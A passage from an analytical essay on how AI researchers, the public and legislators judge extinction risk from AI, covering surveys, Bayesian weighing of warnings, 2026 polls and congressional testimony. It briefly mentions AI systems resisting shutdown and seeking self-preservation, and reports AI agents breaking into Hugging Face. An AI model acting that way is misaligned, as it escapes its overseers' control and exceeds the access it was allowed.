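Some of this criticism is justified. Expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and the wording of the question affected the answers in a way that makes little sense. AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%, double the figure for AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different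 people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random.

The complaint about diversity is weaker. The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16% already shows that researchers disagree widely. AI Impacts also asked how much concern other scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. On that point, its results agree with those of O'Donovan and colleagues.

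Grace has published a response about the methods of both surveys. Anyone who prefers probabilities can object that the open question allows only one answer, so it can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who ranks it second. An airline's safety engineers might all name delays as their greatest worry without thinking crashes were impossible. The open question measures what is on researchers' minds, which is useful for deciding what to discuss with them, but it gives no estimate of how large any risk is.

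Little can be learned from either survey about the people who didn't respond. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were only 4.3% of the 99,516 they had emailed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that roughly 40% of the AI Impacts respondents gave more than a 10% chance to a catastrophic outcome. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how the other 85% would have answered. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

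The bias could also run in different directions. A survey about the future of AI may attract people who think AI will change everything, for better or worse. A survey from a university department that studies science and society may attract researchers who already care about AI's social effects. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying participants and saying little about the survey's topic in the invitation. Payment helps bring in people with no strong views, but it doesn't reveal what kinds of people still didn't respond.

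### Why specialists disagree with one another

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts in the second half of 2024 to find out why their estimates of the risk differed. Most were academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

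The clusters are groups of opinions that tend to go together, and they don't divide the experts into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

Many of the experts knew little about research on AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Among experts who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always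 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the safety literature, not because they have read it and disagree. This is the deficit model again, applied to machine-learning researchers instead of the public. It has the same weakness, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know such terms from their work. Field recruited most of these researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

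Field also ran an experiment that could, in principle, distinguish between the two interpretations. Each participant read one of four passages chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field. The experiment does not support the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, but it was too small to be strong evidence against it.

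Better evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Its 22 participants were split into a concerned group, all of them domain experts, and a sceptical group, most of them superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, discussing each other's reasons and trying to identify what could happen before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other.

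By then the sceptics had met the main arguments for concern and still rejected them, so unfamiliarity can't have been the main reason for their doubts. The participants did agree on what some of the evidence would look like. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

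The groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon disaster might come and how quickly people could respond, rather than whether AI could ever be dangerous. The institute had picked people who disagreed sharply, so the result may not hold for specialists with more moderate views.

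In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, worries also varied with beliefs about AI's future. About half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. This group was more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Yet they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

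### Distance from the technology, and employers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered another explanation for why insiders differ, based on his history of US missile guidance. The engineers who designed the guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures and were often unsure of the figures. People who managed or relied on the missiles but had not done the measurements were much more confident. Outsiders who opposed the programme, or favoured a rival one, were the most doubtful. Uncertainty therefore starts high, falls and then rises again with distance from the work, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

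For AI, this predicts that executives, investors and enthusiastic customers will make the most confident statements, and that the engineers who train the models will be less sure. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support a similar idea, that a technology looks more impressive from a distance, but their evidence is thin. They found a wide variety of worries, but people can disagree without any of them being uncertain, as when half are sure of disaster and half are sure of safety. The British public was also much less impressed by the technology than the researchers were, despite being further from it.

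The Pew surveys fit one side of the certainty trough. A third of the public was unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9% of the experts. But people may be unsure because they have never thought about the question, which is very different from the informed doubts of MacKenzie's outsiders. A proper test would ask engineers, their managers and outsiders the same questions and record how confident each person was. Until then, the trough is a good reason to ask witnesses how closely they have worked on the system in question, but it doesn't prove that the less certain witness is right.

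Specialists' employers may influence their opinions as much as their closeness to the work does. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups differed less on AI's effect on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be good. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI.

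As with the toxicologists, AI specialists may choose employers who suit the opinions they already hold. Company employees may also know of safeguards that academics can't see. Employment seems to affect some opinions more than others, since company employees on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made forecasts of AI progress much like other experts'. The largest differences should therefore be over whether to trust the companies themselves.

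People's work can make them more concerned about AI's risks as well as less. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 out of 5 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Safety researchers have studied the subject most closely, but they also chose it, and their funding depends on other people thinking it important. These surveys include too few of them to separate what they have learned from what they believed before they started.

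### Surveys and the AI of their day

Specialists in these surveys were judging very different machines. The table gives the dates and the share of invited specialists who took part.

| Survey | When specialists answered | Share who took part | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues | Early 2023 | About 26% | ChatGPT was a few months old |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | About 15% | GPT-4 was the leading public model |
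| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4% | Chatbots wrote short programs but seldom finished long tasks alone |
| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | 13% | OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September |
| Field | Second half of 2024 | 10% | As above |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 20% of traceable invitations | AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad |

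All of these specialists answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their opinions may have changed since they answered, and some may now be less alarmed, because anyone who expected disaster soon after ChatGPT has seen several years pass without it. People still cite old answers as if they were current. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those 1,321 researchers gave in 2023.

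Evidence of later opinions comes mainly from statements by individuals. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) collects three from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

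These figures are far above the survey medians, but people who speak publicly about extinction are likely to be the ones who fear it most. The three estimates also measure different things. Williams's figure applies only if governments and companies fail to act. If he thought they had a 50% chance of acting, and that acting would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%.

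## How the public weighs warnings from experts

Few people who hear an estimate such as Hubinger's or Irving's can check the reasoning behind it. They can still learn from it by asking how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. Similarly, people don't need to understand a smoke alarm's sensor to know that an alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire.

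Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an engineer who worked on it then gives a public warning. The listener reckons that this engineer would warn people with probability 0.8 if the system were dangerous, and with probability 0.4 if it were safe, since engineers make mistakes and some enjoy publicity. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of danger is now

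(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.42 ≈ 10%.

If the engineer were more careful, and would warn people about a safe system with probability only 0.1, the same warning would count for much more:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

The weight of a warning depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 2 for the first engineer and 8 for the second. Someone who warns about every new system has a ratio of 1, so their warning should leave the listener's estimate at 5%. Silence is also evidence, and if the first engineer had said nothing, the estimate should have fallen from 5% to about 1.7%. But if a contract had forbidden the engineer to speak, silence would have been very weak evidence.

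A listener's initial estimate of the risk matters as much as their trust in the speaker. Someone who initially put the risk at 0.1% and trusted the careful engineer just as much would raise their estimate to 0.8%, so two reasonable people can hear the same warning, trust the speaker equally and still hold very different estimates.

A warning usually deserves more weight when it requires a personal sacrifice, because fewer people will then give one without good reason. If the first engineer had to resign in order to speak, the probability of a warning might fall from 0.8 to 0.3 if the system is dangerous, but from 0.4 to 0.03 if it is safe. The ratio of the two probabilities would rise from 2 to 10, and the listener would put the chance that the system is dangerous at about 34%. By this reasoning, a researcher who leaves a company over its risks, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September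 2026, gives the public better evidence than one who voices the same fear without giving anything up. But the sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can still be mistaken.

Conflicts of interest, by contrast, make a statement weaker evidence. A chief executive who wants investors to think a product is immensely powerful might call it dangerous whether it is or not, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Reassurance from someone who profits from sales is weak evidence for the same reason. Some statements are harder to interpret. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading American companies to slow down together, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales, which makes the call more credible, but a leading company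 might also gain from rules that hold back its rivals.

Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should raise a listener's estimate of the probability from 5% to about 17%. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, the estimate should rise to only about 10%.

### Trusting experts who agree with us

Listeners have to guess how reliable a speaker is, and their values can affect the guess. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) tested this on 1,500 American adults. The researchers invented authors with doctorates, posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked participants to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading one author's book, and to say whether that author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The credentials stayed the same, but the researchers randomly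 varied whether the author described the risk as high or low.

When the author called climate change an established danger, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were less likely than hierarchical individualists to accept him, by more than 50 points. Readers also divided this way over authors who wrote about concealed handguns and, less strongly, about nuclear waste disposal.

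People who count only the experts who agree with them will think that most experts share their view. In the survey part of the study, each group tended to believe that the scientific consensus matched its own position. Neither group's answers consistently matched reports from the National Academy of Sciences.

Doubting an expert because of their conclusion can be rational. Someone who is certain that the Earth is round has good reason to question the competence of a professor who says it is flat. Participants who already had firm views on climate change could defend their doubts in the same way. That defence is weaker for people whose confidence came from their friends, and the experiment can't distinguish these people from the rest. It measured only whom participants regarded as experts, so it doesn't show whether reading the book would have changed their minds about the risk.

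### Telling people that scientists agree

If people judge expert opinion from a biased selection of experts, one remedy is to tell them what share of all experts agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 people from online convenience samples. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

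The 97% message improved people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile of the control group. It moved beliefs about climate change itself by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, to about the 52nd–54th percentile. Worry rose by 0.05, which could have been chance, and support for public action did not rise directly. Adding the word "crisis" made no further difference.

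An earlier review, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), found almost the same pattern across 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus changed people's perceptions of that consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and their factual beliefs by 0.12.

The larger figure in each study overstates how well the method works, because someone who has just read "97%" can repeat it without believing that the scientists are right. The smaller figures measure the effect of one short message, often on a subject that people had heard about for years, and anyone who had already taken the scientists' opinion into account had little to learn from the percentage.

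The 27-country study found that such messages brought groups closer together, although Kahan and his colleagues' experiment might suggest that they would drive groups further apart. The messages worked better on people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists. These people had started with lower estimates of the consensus. One professor may be easier to dismiss than 97% of a profession. The two experiments also used different questions, and a person can accept that nearly all climate scientists agree but still think they are wrong.

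Nobody could honestly give a comparable message about extinction risk from AI. AI researchers' estimates of that risk vary so widely that anyone summarizing them accurately has to report the disagreement.

### When experts disagree in public

A warning and an equally informative reassurance should cancel out, so it is sensible to become less sure when good experts contradict each other. This becomes a problem when the two experts represent groups of very different size. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side.

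The comments added almost no information to the count, but people who read them perceived less agreement among the experts. They were also worse at telling issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues that divided it, and less likely to think the agreement was strong enough to guide government policy. A hearing with one alarmed witness and one calm witness presents expert opinion in the same way, and publishing a survey of the profession alongside it may not correct the impression of disagreement.

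Even modest scientific disagreement can also weaken public support for a policy. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found this effect in a survey experiment on Americans, reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*. An industry that wants to delay a rule could therefore weaken support for it with just a few credible dissenters.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that messages presenting uncertainty as disagreement between experts usually had negative effects on audiences, for example on their trust or belief. Messages that gave error ranges or probabilities usually had positive effects or none. An expert who tells the public that a risk is between 1% and 20% may therefore lose less trust than two experts who argue on television for 1% and 20%, even though the public would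 learn much the same from both.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, worry that talk of extinction will distract people from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits.

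Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried people much more in every group. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the headlines caused the increase, and the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small drop in concern about immediate harms. But front-page space is more limited than people's capacity to worry about several things at once, so the experiments leave open whether attention to extinction takes news coverage or legislative time away from present harms.

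Headlines are also brief and give readers no speaker to judge, whereas the audience at the Harvard talk spent an hour with one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the evening began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A physicist then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he helped measure the effect of his own warning.

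The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved up by only one. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% chose the same band twice. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so any who left unconvinced are missing from the results.

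| How much people had heard before | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | −4 points |

The four groups started with similar estimates. If people update on testimony according to Bayes' theorem, newcomers should change their estimates most, because the others have already taken these arguments into account. But newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker, which would explain the results equally well. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group means little.

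This audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

Neither study varied the speaker, so neither can show whether people give more weight to warnings that the speaker gave something up to make, or less to warnings from people who stand to gain. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same statement about extinction and randomly attributing it to a company's chief executive, an engineer who had resigned, or a professor with no stake in the company. If people weigh testimony sensibly, the engineer should change their estimates more than the chief executive does.

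### American opinion in September 2026

In September 2026, several prominent people in the AI industry issued warnings within days of each other, which gave pollsters a chance to study them. The most quoted result came from an online poll that Public First, a London firm, ran for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults polled called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

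These answers add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But the question was about the size of the risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without fearing it. Respondents may also have meant different things by "moderate", such as 2% for one and 40% for another.

Poll results depended heavily on the question. Within days of *Politico*'s poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models harming people by acting on their own. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Yet *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered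 voters polled before the September warnings called extinction likely. The table paraphrases three of the questions.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% said moderate or greater; 37% said significant or greater |
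| Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the difference between these figures could come from how the questions were worded, because one person can, without contradiction, think extinction unlikely, call the risk moderate and be somewhat concerned about it. A newspaper graph of the figures would nevertheless show fear nearly tripling in four months.

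Poll wording also matters for policy. Public First offered respondents two choices, and 48% preferred a pause in development while 31% preferred to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A legislator could cite the first poll as support for a moratorium and the second as support for a slowdown.

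The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but this was easy to agree with because the question mentioned no drawbacks of control. The pollsters published no earlier results on speed, but Fox News asked a similar question in December 2025. Eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten favoured moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

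The public was more willing to believe that AI leaders meant their warnings than to trust the leaders themselves. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought the leaders believed what they said about AI killing humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible because a warning against the speaker's own interest can be convincing even from someone untrustworthy. People may also distrust the leaders because they keep building what they say could kill everyone.

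Most voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a political priority. In the poll that Jain reported, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Members of Congress who heard from their voters that summer could have correctly concluded that few would choose a candidate because of the issue.

### Opinion before the warnings

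The best long-running record comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The results below come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2026) and a summary by MarketingProfs.

| Date | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
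| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell and then recovered, all before the September warnings. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so its 45% may not be a real rise from 43% in 2023. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion among effective altruists, pointed out that the phrase "how concerned" in the question is ambiguous. It could mean how worried people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could reasonably tick "very concerned" on the second reading.

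Overall opinion can also stay stable while groups move sharply in opposite directions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who are concerned has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, and has gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure hardly moved.

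Donald Trump, who promotes AI development and dismisses talk of extinction, returned to the presidency between those two polls. Voters may be basing their opinion of AI on their opinion of him, which would fit what Kahan and his colleagues found about values and trust. Voters are still less divided over AI than over climate change. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and Rutgers found that majorities in both parties supported strict regulation.

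### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

Even if concern had clearly risen between spring and autumn, that would not show that the warnings caused the rise. Worry about AI had been growing for years, as *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August. If concern had been rising by one point a month, it would have been about six points higher in a late September poll than in a late March one, even if no expert had issued a warning.

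The warnings also came while Americans were reading about the break-in at Hugging Face, arguments over data centres and an election campaign, any of which could have worried them. Public opinion may even have influenced the warnings, if experts and executives spoke up because they could see that the public was ready to listen.

Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the warnings. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. At the end of September, 53% did. The large rise therefore came before the warnings, and no rise followed them. However, the question concerned daily life, and someone newly afraid of extinction might still expect a chatbot to be useful day to day.

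A poll already under way when the warnings appeared would give better evidence, because researchers could compare people interviewed just before with similar people interviewed just after. Public First began interviewing when the warnings were already in the news, so its poll doesn't allow this comparison.

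## How legislators weigh technical information

The September polls could influence Congress only if its members took an interest in them, and legislators often don't. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) ran a field experiment, a randomised test on people doing their real work, and found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. Legislators can also ignore expert advice. It changes a vote only if someone invites the expert, legislators pay attention and believe what they hear, and that belief outweighs everything else that affects the vote. Researchers usually measure only one of these steps, such as whether legislators click on an expert's link, which doesn't establish whether they would vote for the expert's bill.

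### Who testifies before Congress

Congressional committees hear from outside experts mainly at hearings. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, has the final say over the witnesses, although since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own on at least one day. Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?* sorts the 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 by their organisation. The table gives the larger groups and a few others.

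| Witness's affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Citizens with no organisation | 2.8% |
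| Labour unions | 2.3% |

About one in twelve witnesses before Congress was a researcher. Researchers' share grew over the period, but Congress now calls about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s.

Officials and researchers also used a higher proportion of words associated with analysis than other witnesses did, according to a count by Ban and her colleagues of two decades of House testimony. The average witness spoke about 1,900 words, and an official used roughly 32 more analytical words than an ordinary citizen. That is a small difference, and counting words can't show whether the analysis was right.

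Committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and company representatives to hearings held without a bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups once there was a bill to discuss. Ban and colleagues think that chairs are still learning at the earlier hearings and building a case at the later ones. Unions may also have little to comment on until a bill has been written.

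Party politics also affects which witnesses committees call. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about 2 points. The agencies' staff presumably knew as much as before, but they now worked for a president of the opposing party. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two committees that had relied on it most cut their share of research witnesses by at least 24%.

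### Witnesses on AI

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. These totals come from her list of witnesses.

| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| University and technology industry, past or present | 3 |
| Other researchers or former staff of technology companies | 2 |
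| University only | 3 |
| University, formerly civil society | 1 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** |

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, which is true only if any past or present tie to the industry counts. Thirteen of the 21 (62%) had such a tie, and eight (38%) had a purely industry background. These counts don't measure what the witnesses argued, and the 13 include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives.

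Even the narrow count is far above the corporate share in the longer record, and none of the 21 came from a federal agency, normally the largest source of witnesses. But six hearings of one subcommittee may not be typical of Congress. For a 2025 House hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists a technology trade association president, a think-tank economist and a Brookings Institution scholar invited by the minority. All four witnesses at a Senate hearing on competition with China were company executives, and The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that they all urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects.

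Senators can also drop the qualifications from what they hear. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. Leach argues that senators often treated such hopes as established facts. She is a strong critic of the industry and picked her quotations as illustrations, so they don't show how common the habit was or whether Blumenthal got the idea from Altman.

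Blumenthal also said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this view to the industry's claim that AI is inevitable. But Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush without law enforcement, so he evidently thought it was dangerous. A legislator can believe a warning and still not act on it because he expects the proposed remedy to fail.

State legislators have fewer staff to check what witnesses and lobbyists tell them. Some Democratic state lawmakers who work on AI compare notes in a private group chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's assembly, said they ask one another whether lobbyists are telling them all the same things. This is a sensible test for people who can't judge the technical claims themselves. It will catch a company that gives lawmakers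 in different states different accounts, though it will miss a falsehood repeated to all of them.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Most experts never get to testify, and many try email instead. In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of every US state legislator, more than 7,300 in all. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, all inviting legislators to a webinar on AI policy (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*).

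The emails combined three kinds of content with two framings. Some offices received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information in neutral language, with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One framing stressed economic and international competition, and the other stressed ethics and social effects.

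Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the linked material or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and narratives raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that narratives work better. The ethical and economic framings did equally well within each party.

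Both percentages are relative to the base rate, the share of control offices that engaged, so they don't show how many offices engaged. If the groups were equal in size and the base rate was 5%, about 122 of 2,433 control offices would have engaged, compared with 156 of those sent expert information and 163 of those sent a narrative. That is 41 more offices for the narrative than for the control email, and 93% of the offices sent the narrative would not have engaged. With a base rate of 20%, the same 34% rise would mean about 165 more offices.

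A click on a link doesn't show that anyone changed their view. A staff member may have clicked out of curiosity, and an opponent of regulation may have clicked to see what the other side was saying. People also clicked before reading the linked material, so clicks can't measure whether it convinced them. Attending a webinar takes more time and is a better sign of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind either.

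The experiment shows that legislators respond to stories even on technical subjects. Experts can use this to get attention, but it should worry legislators who want accurate beliefs, because a good story may not be typical. Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead to the wrong man being taken into custody, but not how often that happens.

Emails on other subjects have had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials about addiction, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails, sent to legislators who were already active on the issue. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma and included its cost to the legislator's own state in some of the emails. A legislator's party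 may therefore affect the response to some messages but not others.

Legislative offices engaged more with the AI emails in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had done less on AI. Neither factor was randomised, so other differences between the states may explain these results. If staffing is the reason, email campaigns mostly reach the legislatures that least need outside help.

### Private briefings in a state legislature

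Adam Zelizer took a job as an intern to run an experiment on what legislators do with information (*Legislating while Learning*, 2018). He worked for the bipartisan veterans' caucus in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. He prepared reports on 16 bills about veterans and offered private briefings to 76 of the 99 members, and all 76 accepted. He briefed each one on four bills chosen at random, explaining the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost.

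Zelizer then recorded which bills each member cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. Members cosponsored the bill in 41 of the 304 cases where they had been briefed on it (13.5%) and in 74 of the 912 cases where they had not (8.1%). The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). That is a relative increase of more than 60%, but only about 16 extra signatures.

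The briefings may have worked only by reminding members that the bills existed. One bill provides some evidence against this, because members briefed on it supported it less, and a reminder should not have had that effect. The bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefing. Among members he had not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those he had briefed.

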